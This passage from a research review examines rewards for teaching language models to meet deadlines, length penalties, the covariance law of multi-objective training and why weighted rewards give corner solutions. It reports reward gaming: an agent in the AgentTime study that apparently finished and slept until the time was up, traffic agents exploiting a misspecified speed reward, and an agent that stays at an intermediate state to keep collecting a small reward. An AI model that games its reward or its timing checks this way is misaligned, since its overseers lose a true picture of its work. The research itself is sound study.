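A correct answer exactly at the deadline earns 1.0, one at half the budget 0.88, and one at a tenth of the budget 0.66. The sine curve flattens near the deadline, so the model gains little by using the last moments and risks losing the whole reward. Unlike the plain hard gate, this scheme rewards the model for stopping on time even when it has no solution, by giving it 0.1. In the ten-second example, stopping on time earns 0.235 on average and overrunning earns 0.

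*Timely Machine* recorded how long each problem took without a deadline, then set a tight limit of 0.75 times that. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived in time on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (easier mathematics problems).

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Examples only | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
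| Examples, then GRPO without a time term | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Examples, then Timely-RL | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The model answered on time more often, and its accuracy, with late answers counted as wrong, rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME, from 20% to 36% on GPQA and from 42% to 52% on MATH. It was still late on nearly half of the problems in each set.

Most of the improvement in punctuality came from the examples, and the evidence that the time-aware reward itself helped is weak. The reward added nothing on MATH, four points on GPQA and 6.6 points on AIME. AIME scores move in steps of 3.3 points, so the gain there is probably two problems out of 30.

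The third row of the table is more informative about competing rewards. When the model had learned punctuality from the examples and was then trained without a time term, its on-time rate fell on all three sets, and on MATH it returned to the untrained model's level. Similarly, the model in Singh's curriculum learned to pace and then lost the ability when he trained it on correctness. The model, tasks and measure of punctuality here all differed from Singh's, so his result is less likely to have been an accident of his setup.

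Another student project from the Stanford course also found that examples worked better than a reward. In *Budget-Conditioned Tool Use for Countdown Reasoning*, De Donno gave a very small model (half a billion parameters) a Python interpreter for solving Countdown puzzles. The prompt allowed up to K uses of the interpreter, with K between 0 and 3. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each use beyond K subtracted 0.8.

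The model stopped using the interpreter, whatever the budget. Before this stage, it had used the interpreter 3.3 times per puzzle on average. The penalty for three uses is zero when the budget K is 3 and 2.4 when K is 0. It averages 1.2 over the four budgets, which is more than the reward for a correct answer, so giving up the interpreter was an easy way to avoid the penalty. Using it exactly K times would have been better, but the model did not learn to do this. In a separate test with an enforced limit, even one use raised the share of correct attempts from 18% to about 30%.

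Here the cost term dominated, the reverse of most of Singh's runs. When De Donno instead trained the model on examples in which the number of uses equalled K, it averaged 0, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.7 uses for the four budgets. De Donno trained most settings only once and tested on 50 puzzles, so the project supports the comparison only for this small model.

### How much of the time was needed

A model can become faster without becoming less accurate if much of its reasoning was unnecessary, which researchers call overthinking. An overthinking model is not on the Pareto front for speed and accuracy, because shorter reasoning would be just as accurate.

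Qwen3-8B could write much less on the mathematics problems with little loss of accuracy. At the 1,000-token budget, the hard-gate model wrote about a quarter as much as the correctness-only model and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Countdown probably leaves less room for shortening, because the model has to try combinations until one works, so a hard gate there might have produced a model that finishes on time but has low accuracy. Singh did not test this, so the two experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from the task.

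A small simulation in *Engagement Process* involves a real conflict between speed and accuracy. A simple learning program chose one of five ways of thinking about a task with a deadline, and the slower ways were more accurate. When thinking took no time in training, the program chose the slowest way in about 94% of cases. It missed 79% of its deadlines when tested with a running clock, and succeeded in 16.1% of cases. A program trained with the clock running chose the slowest way 21% of the time, missed no deadlines and succeeded in 46.7% of cases. A learner can thus handle a real trade-off when lateness has its full consequences in training, although choosing among five options is far simpler than deciding after every token whether to continue.

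Most work on shortening a model's reasoning counts tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) developed L1, which, as Singh summarises it, trains a model to reach a token length stated in the prompt. This is the closest of the length methods to pacing, since the user sets the target for each problem. Arora and Zanette (2025) rewarded shorter correct answers without a target. A common reward of that kind, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out, is

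R = c × (1 − γL)

where γ is a small charge per token. With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.95 and one of 5,000 tokens earns 0.50. The formula contains no budget, so it can make a model brief but can't teach it to think longer when a user allows more time.

According to *Think Dense, Not Long*, simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often makes the model perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't adjust to the difficulty of the problem. If a hard problem needs 5,000 tokens, the penalty above takes away half the reward for solving it. A rambling solution of the same length to an easy problem gets the same penalty, although the model could have avoided it by writing less.

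Several designs therefore vary the penalty with difficulty. Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiply the charge per token by the share of attempts that solved the problem, an idea that Singh adapted for his untested difficulty-aware reward. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) switches the penalty off completely until the accuracy of the group reaches a threshold, and then increases it as accuracy improves. It measures excess length from the shortest correct answer in the group:

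excess = (L − L_shortest) / L_window, limited to between 0 and 1

For example, if the shortest correct answer has 400 tokens and the window is 1,000, an answer of 900 tokens has an excess of 0.5. The shortest correct answer is a sensible reference point because it shows that the model can solve the problem at that length. The design is meant to prevent answers that are short but wrong or accurate but wordy.

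*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further and sometimes pays for length. For each question it compares the accuracy of short and long answers, and then uses the reward

R = c + d × L / L_max

Here d is −1 if short answers are more accurate, +1 if long ones are, and 0 if there is no difference. The paper describes correctness as the principal term, and no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. On average, however, a gain in one term can offset an equal loss in the other, so a less accurate model can get a higher reward. When d is −1, a model that is 70% accurate and uses 60% of the maximum length earns 0.1, while one that is 50% accurate and uses 20% of the length earns 0.3. For this reward to protect accuracy, the length term would need a weight well below 1.

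Difficulty-aware penalties remove the pressure to be quick on hard problems, where a model needs more time. This suits a designer who wants to save computation, but it is too lenient for a user with a fixed deadline, who needs answers to the hard problems on time too.

### Meeting a deadline and using the time

Pacing can mean meeting a deadline, which requires only that t is no greater than T, or using the whole budget, which requires t to be close to T. Someone waiting for an answer in a conversation usually just wants the deadline met, while someone who asks a program to improve a design for an hour usually wants it to use the full hour.

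The correlation r that Singh used does not exactly measure whether a model meets its deadlines or how much of the available time it uses. A model that always answers after a tenth of its budget has r = 1 and meets every deadline, but it leaves 90% of the time unused. A model whose answer times were random but always under one second would also meet every deadline in Singh's test, where budgets started at one second, yet its r would be about 0.

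The hard-gate model in *Engagement Process* learned to stay within its token budget but learned very little about using more tokens when the budget grew. When the budget increased eightfold, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the model's average length grew by a factor of 2.4, and it used only 14% of the largest budget. Its reward gave it no incentive to use more. Timely-RL rewards both behaviors, but its bonus for using time is hard to justify on easy problems. In one published example, the trained model solved a geometry problem in 1.36 seconds with a limit of 5.31 seconds. Under the training reward, this answer would have earned about 0.76, while the same answer given at the deadline would have earned 1.0.

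A deadline in seconds also differs from a budget in tokens. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, because the model could generate only about 600 tokens per answer in that time, down from 1,500. Even a model with perfect control of its token count would have missed many of these deadlines without a measure of its current generation speed.

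Whichever deadline applies, accuracy and punctuality have to be measured on the same answers. If 60% of a model's answers are on time and 60% are correct, the share that is both could be anything from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the two rates gives 36%, which is right only if late answers are correct as often as on-time ones. Late answers may well be correct more often, because the model spent longer on them.

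Barazandeh and colleagues compared the value of late and on-time answers in a simulated laboratory. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, had to accept or reject material samples, and the system automatically rejected a sample if the answer came too late. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1 point. With a 2.1-second deadline, late answers would have been worth about 0.25 points more than automatic rejection on average, while on-time answers were worth about 0.05 points more. Because the deadline discarded the more valuable answers, multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the actual benefit of letting the model reason.

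### How well current agents keep to a requested time

The newest commercial systems differ widely in how well they control their working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Each agent attempted 222 tasks three times, with a short, a medium and a long requested working time. These times ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the agents could check a clock.

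| Agent | Within 5% of the request | More than 5% early | More than 5% late | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | factor of 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | factor of 1.77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | factor of 2.86 |

When the requested time for the same task grew 16-fold, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, so it usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. The differences largely remained when the researchers ran Astra in Anthropic's software and Fable in OpenAI's, so they came mainly from the models and much less from the software around them.

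The ranking depends on whether the goal is to work for a full period or to finish by a deadline. The agents were instructed to work for the full period, so stopping early counted as a failure. If the requested time had been a deadline, with the same 5% tolerance, Fable would have met it in 59% of runs and Sol in 52%. The test did not include an instruction to finish by a certain time, and the agents might have behaved differently under one.

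An agent could also keep to the time without doing useful work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of Astra's runs from their transcripts. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to have finished and then deliberately slept until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. A bonus for elapsed time would encourage this behaviour, although nothing in the study connects the behaviour to a particular reward.

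Each agent got the same score with its longest and shortest requested times on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and a higher score with the longest on about a quarter. Most of these tasks therefore put little pressure on an agent to choose between punctuality and quality, unlike Countdown under a short deadline. Astra's good timekeeping shows that a highly capable model can follow a time instruction closely, but not that it could keep doing so while training rewarded it for answers that need more time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that reinforcement learning on tasks with explicit time instructions could teach this kind of control, but they did not test this by training a model.

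## Why does training wear away a property that nothing in the reward attacks?

A property can decline without any penalty if it uses up something the rewarded property needs, such as time. It can also decline because outputs that have it tend to score below average, so each update makes them less likely. Economists developed the first explanation to study employees' pay, and other researchers later applied it to AI. The second comes from the mathematics of a single training update.

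### Paying for one task out of two

A school can test pupils' basic skills, but it can't easily measure whether a teacher encourages curiosity. If the school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers have a reason to move time from curiosity to basic skills, even though the pay scheme doesn't penalise curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled such cases mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, and giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others.

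When measurement is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

pay = B₁ − B₂ × k

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort is worth on the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and k is 0.6, the employer should pay only 0.4 for the measured task. If the unmeasured task is worth 2, the formula gives −0.2, so any positive bonus does harm. When the tasks support each other, k is negative and the employer should pay more than the measured task is worth by itself.

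One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is the home remodelling contract, which rarely includes a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They explain that homeowners have difficulty measuring courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these qualities entirely, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. A bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, so a fixed wage is best. Commercial builders often do have such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyers' ability to specify and check quality. In Singh's experiment, by contrast, the reward measured correctness and the model lost its timing.

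In GRPO, the counterpart of a fixed wage is a reward that is the same for every rollout. With that reward, the model would keep its pacing but learn nothing. An employer can accept a fixed wage because a person on one still does useful work, but a developer can't accept a constant reward when the goal of training is to make the model more accurate.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this kind of economics to reward design. It argues that researchers should treat incomplete rewards as a fundamental problem, as economists treat incomplete contracts, and not merely as a result of poor engineering.

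### What happens if optimisation continues

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much a designer eventually loses by leaving something out of the reward. In their model, the designer values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses some of a limited resource, so only certain combinations are possible. The reward covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing the reward until it is as close as possible to the maximum.

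Suppose two attributes, x and y, share one unit of a resource, so x + y = 1. The designer's utility is √x + √y, so each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The reward is x alone, and the system starts at x = 0.3.

| x (the reward) | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

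Utility rises at first because x is scarce. Initially, a small amount of the resource adds 0.91 utility per unit when it goes to x and 0.60 when it goes to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this value the attribute's sensitivity. The two sensitivities are equal at x = 0.5, and beyond that point each further transfer from y to x lowers the designer's utility. The reward rises throughout, so the turning point can't be detected from the reward alone.

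Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce an unrewarded attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one and earn a higher reward, so it would not have settled.

An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster. The second theorem gives conditions under which the designer's utility falls below any chosen level. First, for every utility level, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce the first condition. If utility in the example were 2x + y, every transfer from y to x would be an improvement, and rewarding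 x alone would do no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe remedies. The designer can hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, or periodically revise the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, the first remedy achieves nothing because holding y at 0.7 keeps x at 0.3. It can help if some of the resource is unused, or if the reward covers several attributes that the system can trade against each other.

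The theorems depend on the resource limit. If the system starts with x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, a fifth of the resource is idle, and x can rise to 0.5 without reducing y. Optimisation would still reduce y in the end, because every unit of y takes up room that x could use. But if y uses none of the resource that x needs, the proof of the first theorem fails, since reducing y frees nothing for x. A designer therefore has to check whether the two properties share a resource. The theorems also apply only to attributes that the reward leaves out, so they can't explain why a property with a small reward of its own disappears.

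### How one update moves a property

Lu and Jiang give a rule that covers both rewarded and unrewarded properties. It uses covariance, which is positive if outputs that score above average on one measure tend to score above average on another, and negative if they tend to score below average on the other.

Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a to a certain prompt, and s(a) the combined score that training maximises. Lu and Jiang consider an update that raises the average score as much as possible while paying a charge for moving away from the current probabilities. The solution multiplies each probability by an exponential factor:

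p_new(a) = p(a) × exp(η × s(a)) / Z

Here η is the size of the step, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a small step, exp(η × s) is close to 1 + η × s, and Z is close to 1 + η × s̄, where s̄ is the average score. This gives

p_new(a) ≈ p(a) × (1 + η × (s(a) − s̄))

An answer that scores above average becomes more likely and one that scores below average becomes less likely. Now let g(a) measure any property of the answer, such as whether it arrived on time. Multiplying both sides by g(a) and adding up over all answers gives the covariance law:

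change in the average of g ≈ η × Cov(g, s)

The error is on the order of η², so it is negligible for small steps. With many prompts, we average the covariance over them. Training can change the property g even if g does not appear in the score. For example, if punctual answers are correct less often than late ones, rewarding only correctness makes the model less punctual.

When the score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts. For R = c + λ × f, where f is 1 for an answer on time and 0 for a late one, it is

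Cov(f, R) = Cov(f, c) + λ × Var(f)

The second part is always positive if answers vary in timing, because rewarding timing favours punctual answers. The first part can be negative and larger in magnitude. In the group of four rollouts from the first section, Cov(f, c) is −0.125 and the variance of f is 0.1875. With λ = 0.2 the total is −0.0875, so the update makes the model's answers later. The total reaches zero at λ = 2/3, the same value at which the late rollout's advantage changed sign.

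### The two-output example

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that produces only two outputs, where the one that is better for the property has the lower combined score. For example, the model might either guess wrongly on time or answer correctly but late. Under R = c + 0.2 × f, the guess scores 0.2 and the late answer scores 1. The model starts by answering late 20% of the time, and η is 0.5.

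| Updates | On time | Average score | Cov(f, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.36 | −0.128 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.42 | −0.158 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.72 | −0.182 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.95 | −0.051 |

The law predicts that the first update will lower the on-time share by 0.5 × 0.128, or 6.4 percentage points. The exact fall is 7.2 points, because the step is fairly large. Each update multiplies the odds of a late answer by the same factor, about 1.5, but the on-time share falls fastest when late and on-time answers are about equally common. An engineer who checked after only one update would therefore underestimate how fast the share falls later.

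The example leaves out answers that are both correct and on time, which are what the designer wants. Suppose such answers make up 1% of the model's outputs at the start, taken from the 80% that are punctual. They score 1.2, more than either of the other kinds. The on-time share still falls at first, to 17% after 10 updates, because late correct answers are much more common. It then recovers to 50% after 30 updates and 95% after 60. The covariance has changed sign, which Lu and Jiang note can happen as the policy changes.

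If the reward is correctness alone, this recovery never happens. Late and on-time correct answers both score 1, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1 and the on-time share settles at about 5%. Even a small timing reward can therefore matter in the long run. In practice, though, training may stop too early, or the model may produce the ideal answer so rarely that no rollout contains it, and reweighting can't raise the probability of an answer if it starts at zero.

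The exponential formula also assumes that each answer's probability can change independently, but a neural network produces all its answers with the same parameters, so an update that favours one answer alters the probabilities of others. For networks, Lu and Jiang prove a more complicated condition. They show that the clipping in GRPO preserves an improvement as long as it removes a small enough part of the update.

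### How often it happens

Lu and Jiang tested ten ways of combining rewards on each of three small models, using MATH-500 mathematics problems. They counted a run as interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than both the noise and 15% of its range, while another objective improved after that peak. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. When they repeated the runs with GRPO, 21 of 30 showed interference, all but one on the Qwen2.5 models.

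The definition compares the end of a run with its peak, so some models that meet it still gained from training. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base under equal weights rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. The instruction-tuned version lost accuracy overall, starting at 0.48 and finishing between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the method.

Other tasks and larger models gave mixed results:

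| Task | Model | Property | Start | End | Tokens per answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | Programs that pass their tests | 0.57 | 0.42 | 19 |
| Summaries (XSum) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | Coverage of the reference summary | 0.24 | 0.05 | about 4 |
| Mathematics | Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.38 | about 100 |
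| Mathematics | Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.51 | about 100 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-8B-Base | Accuracy | 0.31 | 0.80 | about 650 |

In every row where a property declined, the answers became very short. Programs had started at 73 tokens and summaries at 44. As in Singh's experiment, the properties competed over length, but here correctness was the one that suffered. All of these runs rewarded conciseness, and an answer counted as concise if it was shorter than the average of all the model's training answers so far. That average fell as the answers got shorter, so the pressure to shorten never ended. Lu and Jiang did not test a fixed limit, which might have done less damage.

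The summaries show a conflict that the designers built in. Coverage measures how much of the reference summary's wording the model reproduces, while "faithfulness" measures how much of the model's own wording appears in the reference. A four-word summary can score well on faithfulness because it has few words that could be missing from the reference. Faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79 as coverage fell sharply.

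These results can't show how common interference is. The three small models come from two closely related families, and Lu and Jiang chose rewards that a computer can check by rule. They found no interference on grade-school mathematics or on a safety dataset. Combining these rewards doesn't always damage accuracy, since Qwen3-8B-Base also cut its answers from about 1,900 tokens to 650 while becoming much more accurate.

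### Declines that the covariance law misses

On an instruction-following task, the law correctly predicted which objective would decline. "Helpfulness", which the reward measured by word count, had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts, far more than any other objective. Helpfulness fell by 0.04, while the model's success at following instructions rose by 0.19.

Negative covariance with the combined score did not explain the largest declines. In the programming runs, the share of passing programs fell from 0.57 to 0.42, but its covariance with the combined score was positive on average and negative on practically no prompts. Coverage in the summaries collapsed although its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36, also without negative covariances. On the safety dataset, the helpfulness score rose from 0.39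 to 0.72 although its average covariance was slightly negative.

Lu and Jiang explain the mismatches by saying that the law describes only a single update, but this can't be the whole explanation, because if every update raised an objective a little, the updates together should raise it too. The decline must come from something the law leaves out, such as the error in large steps, the effect of shared parameters, or differences between training and test problems. The published averages don't show which.

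Standard measures of conflict also missed the problem. Lu and Jiang calculated the direction in which each objective alone would have moved the model's parameters. On three models, these directions were mostly slightly aligned or unrelated, and seldom opposed. The objectives therefore interfered without the direct opposition that many methods for combining objectives try to detect.

Because a law about single updates can't explain why some models improve on everything, Lu and Jiang added an analysis of the whole course of training. It relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If V is the average combined score and V* its maximum, the condition is

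½ × (size of the gradient)² ≥ μ × (V* − V), with μ > 0

The gradient is the direction and steepness of the fastest improvement. Under the condition, the gradient can't vanish while the score is still far from its maximum, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution. If μ is very small or negative, this guarantee is weak or absent, and a model may stall with high scores on the easy objectives and low scores on the hard ones. In the analysis, μ is larger if the model already gives the best answer a high probability, if that answer has a high score, and if the adjustments for its tokens reinforce each other.

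This might explain why the same procedure worked on one model and failed on another, but Lu and Jiang could not check it. Calculating μ for a modern language model takes too much computation, and a training method they derived from the idea did not produce the gains they wanted. The condition also depends on the probability of the best answer, which can be extremely small. If a model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so the condition would fail for almost any model, including those that improved on every objective. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees progress only on the combined score, which can rise while one objective falls.

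### Larger models and longer training

Earlier experiments suggested that the problem grows with a system's abilities. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

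The failures could be abrupt. In one simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which let the motorway traffic flow freely. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

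Four of the nine rewards contained the right terms with the wrong weights, which is the case closest to a small timing bonus. Only one of the four, which penalized lane changes too lightly, led to worse true results as networks grew. Wrong weights were therefore less dangerous in this study than rewards that measured the wrong thing, although four cases are too few for a firm rule. Longer training could also do harm. In the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as in the example with √x + √y.

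Pan and colleagues also found that the faulty and the true reward were positively correlated in most of their settings, including some where the true reward fell. This is consistent with the covariance law, because they compared separately trained networks and the law concerns the next update of one network. But a positive correlation at one moment is weak evidence that the true reward won't have fallen by the end of training.

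Lu and Jiang's experiments give some newer evidence on model size. Under equal weights, accuracy on MATH-500 fell 0.15 from its peak with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and 0.36 with the 7B version, although the larger model's runs varied widely. That agrees with the earlier trend. But Qwen3-8B-Base, which is larger still, improved on every objective, so size alone doesn't determine whether accuracy falls.

The theoretical paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how small a fault in the reward can be. In its example, the agent gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate state gives an average of M/20 per step. If the agent could reach the goal only once every 100 steps, it would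 average about M/100 per step, so it gets more reward by never leaving the intermediate state. A reward term can thus dominate because the agent can collect it continually, even if each reward is small.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same exponential reweighting as Lu and Jiang. It treats the reward as a mixture of true quality q and a spurious feature z:

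reward = α × q + (1 − α) × z

Under the covariance law, quality falls if (1 − α) × Cov(q, z) is negative and larger in magnitude than α × Var(q). The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability in the training data.

### Do these accounts explain the loss of pacing?

The resource account fits Singh's correctness-only run on short budgets, where correctness needed time and the reward didn't include time. It fits less well on long budgets. Answering early there also lowers the correlation but doesn't improve accuracy, so that part of the pacing disappeared only because nothing rewarded the model for waiting. The account is also consistent with *Engagement Process*, where accuracy depended little on the extra time.

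The covariance law also applies to the runs that did reward timing. The invented model from the previous section answers correctly with probability 0.15 if it stops at the ten-second deadline and 0.50 if it stops at 23 seconds. For the case where it does each half of the time, the table gives the covariance between being on time and the reward, both unscaled and divided by the reward's standard deviation, which approximates what GRPO does. The last column gives the correlation between answer time and budget that Singh found after training.

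| Reward | Covariance | After division | Singh's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −0.088 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Multiplicative | −0.017 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| Additive, λ = 0.30 | −0.045 | −0.10 | +0.90 |

The first two rows fit. The multiplicative reward still favours late answers, but less strongly, and that model kept slightly more of its pacing. The third row doesn't fit, because the law predicts a loss of pacing and Singh's model paced better than before. The invented probabilities may explain the mismatch. If the longer attempts of Singh's untrained model were only slightly more accurate than its short ones, a bonus of 0.30 would have made the covariance positive from the start. Singh did not report how correctness varied with time among attempts at the same puzzle, which would settle this.

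The choice of model also cannot account for the loss by itself. Singh trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which belongs to the same family as the two Qwen3 models that improved on accuracy, conciseness and clarity together in most of Lu and Jiang's runs. The tasks, rewards and training stages differed, so a model that easily combines one set of objectives may still lose a property when the objectives change.

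## Why does changing the weight so often fail to give a middle result?

When a designer gradually raises the weight on timing to correct a model that is accurate but late, often nothing changes for several increases, and then the model suddenly becomes punctual and inaccurate. One cause is that if the available policies trade accuracy for timing at a constant rate, a weighted sum is highest for either the most accurate policy or the most punctual one. Another is that training doesn't always reach the policy with the highest reward. The numbers from Singh's additive runs suggest this second cause, although the runs resemble the first.

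### Why the best policy sits at a corner

The invented model from earlier illustrates the weakness of a weighted sum. It is correct with probability 0.15 if it stops at its ten-second deadline and 0.50 if it stops at 23 seconds. Its timing score is 1 in the first case and 10/23, or about 0.435, in the second.

The model could also toss a weighted coin before each puzzle and stop late on a share q of them. Its averages would then be

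accuracy = 0.15 + 0.35q

timing = 1 − 0.565q

As q goes from 0 to 1, these two averages move along a straight line. The same is true of any two policies, so every point on the line segment between two achievable results is also achievable. This means the set of achievable results is convex.

Under R = c + λ × f, the average reward is

0.15 + λ + q × (0.35 − 0.565λ)

If the bracket is positive, every extra slow attempt raises the reward, so the best choice is q = 1. If it is negative, the best choice is q = 0. The best choice switches at λ = 0.62, the threshold calculated earlier for this example.

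| λ | Always stop at 10 s | Half and half | Always stop at 23 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0.717 |
| 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.761 |
| 0.65 | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.899 | 0.848 |

The half-and-half policy never earns more than every other policy. At the threshold, all mixtures earn the same reward, so even there the reward does not push training toward the middle.

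*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the achievable long-run averages in problems with finitely many states and actions as a convex polytope, which is a polygon when there are two objectives. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. For any weighted sum of the objectives, at least one corner achieves the best value, and every corner on the Pareto front is best for some set of positive weights.

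The compromises lie on the edges between corners of the front. Two neighbouring corners correspond to policies that differ in a single state, so a designer can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising between the two policies' actions in that state. The right odds are not always obvious, because the two policies may visit the state at different rates. If the first policy spends 20% of its time there and the second spends 60%, a result halfway between them requires taking the first policy's action on only 25% of visits.

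These results cover all possible policies. A neural network can represent only some of them, and training finds fewer still, so the outcomes a language model reaches need not form a convex set.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose the model can also stop at 15 seconds, which gives a timing score of 0.667. Whether any weight selects this middle option depends on its accuracy. A coin toss with the same timing score would be correct 35.6% of the time.

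If the model is correct 40% of the time at 15 seconds, it beats the coin toss, and the front bulges outwards. Stopping at 15 seconds is then the best choice for every λ between 0.43 and 0.75.

If the middle option is correct only 30% of the time, the front curves inwards. The middle option then beats the quick one only if λ is below 0.45 and the slow one only if λ is above 0.86. No weight makes it the best of the three, although neither of the other two is better on both objectives.

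Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained this failure geometrically. Optimizing a weighted sum finds the point where a straight line, tilted according to the weights, last touches the achievable set. The line touches the set where its boundary bulges outward and misses any points in a hollow.

They also explained why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced results, even if the front has no hollows. The weight selects a slope, and on a nearly straight front a small change in slope covers a long distance. For example, suppose the best accuracy available at a timing score f is

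0.60 − 0.30f − 0.05f²

Adding λ × f and maximising the sum gives f = (λ − 0.30) / 0.10, limited to between 0 and 1. Intermediate values of f therefore occur only when λ is between 0.30 and 0.40. A designer who tried λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would see only f = 0 and f = 1, although λ = 0.35 would give f = 0.5.

A hollow matters only if randomising is ruled out. In the example, choosing between the quick and slow options by a fair coin toss gives an accuracy of 0.325 and a timing score of 0.717. Both are better than the scores from stopping at 15 seconds, where accuracy is 0.30. Alternating between options sometimes works too. Roijers and colleagues describe three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Alternating between the first two gives an average of 1.5 on each objective without randomising.

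But people may object to a policy that is good only on average. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who flips a coin to choose a patient's treatment. Hayes and colleagues consider a dam whose controller has some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir, which would be unacceptable no matter how good the other outcomes were. With the coin toss between quick and slow answers, half the users would get punctual answers that are mostly wrong, and the other half would wait more than twice the time they asked for.

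### The jump in the pacing experiment came at the wrong weight

Singh calls the additive reward a "knife-edge" because the trained models switched from accurate to well paced between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.30, and he concludes that no weight achieves both accuracy and good pacing. Three weights are too few to establish this, since a narrow range of weights between 0.15 and 0.30 could still produce a compromise, but the sudden switch is what a straight edge would produce.

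However, the position of the switch does not fit. Under the λ = 0.30 reward, the λ = 0.30 model earns at most 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47, while the λ = 0.15 model would earn 0.50 for correctness alone.

The λ = 0.15 model would also earn some reward for timing. The simulated clock never goes beyond about 72 seconds and the budgets average about 20, so even if it answered as slowly as possible, its answers would have an average timing score of 0.28. It answered 58% of the puzzles, which adds about 0.05 to its reward if unanswered puzzles earn nothing. Its total is therefore at least 0.55, compared with at most 0.47 for the model trained with this reward.

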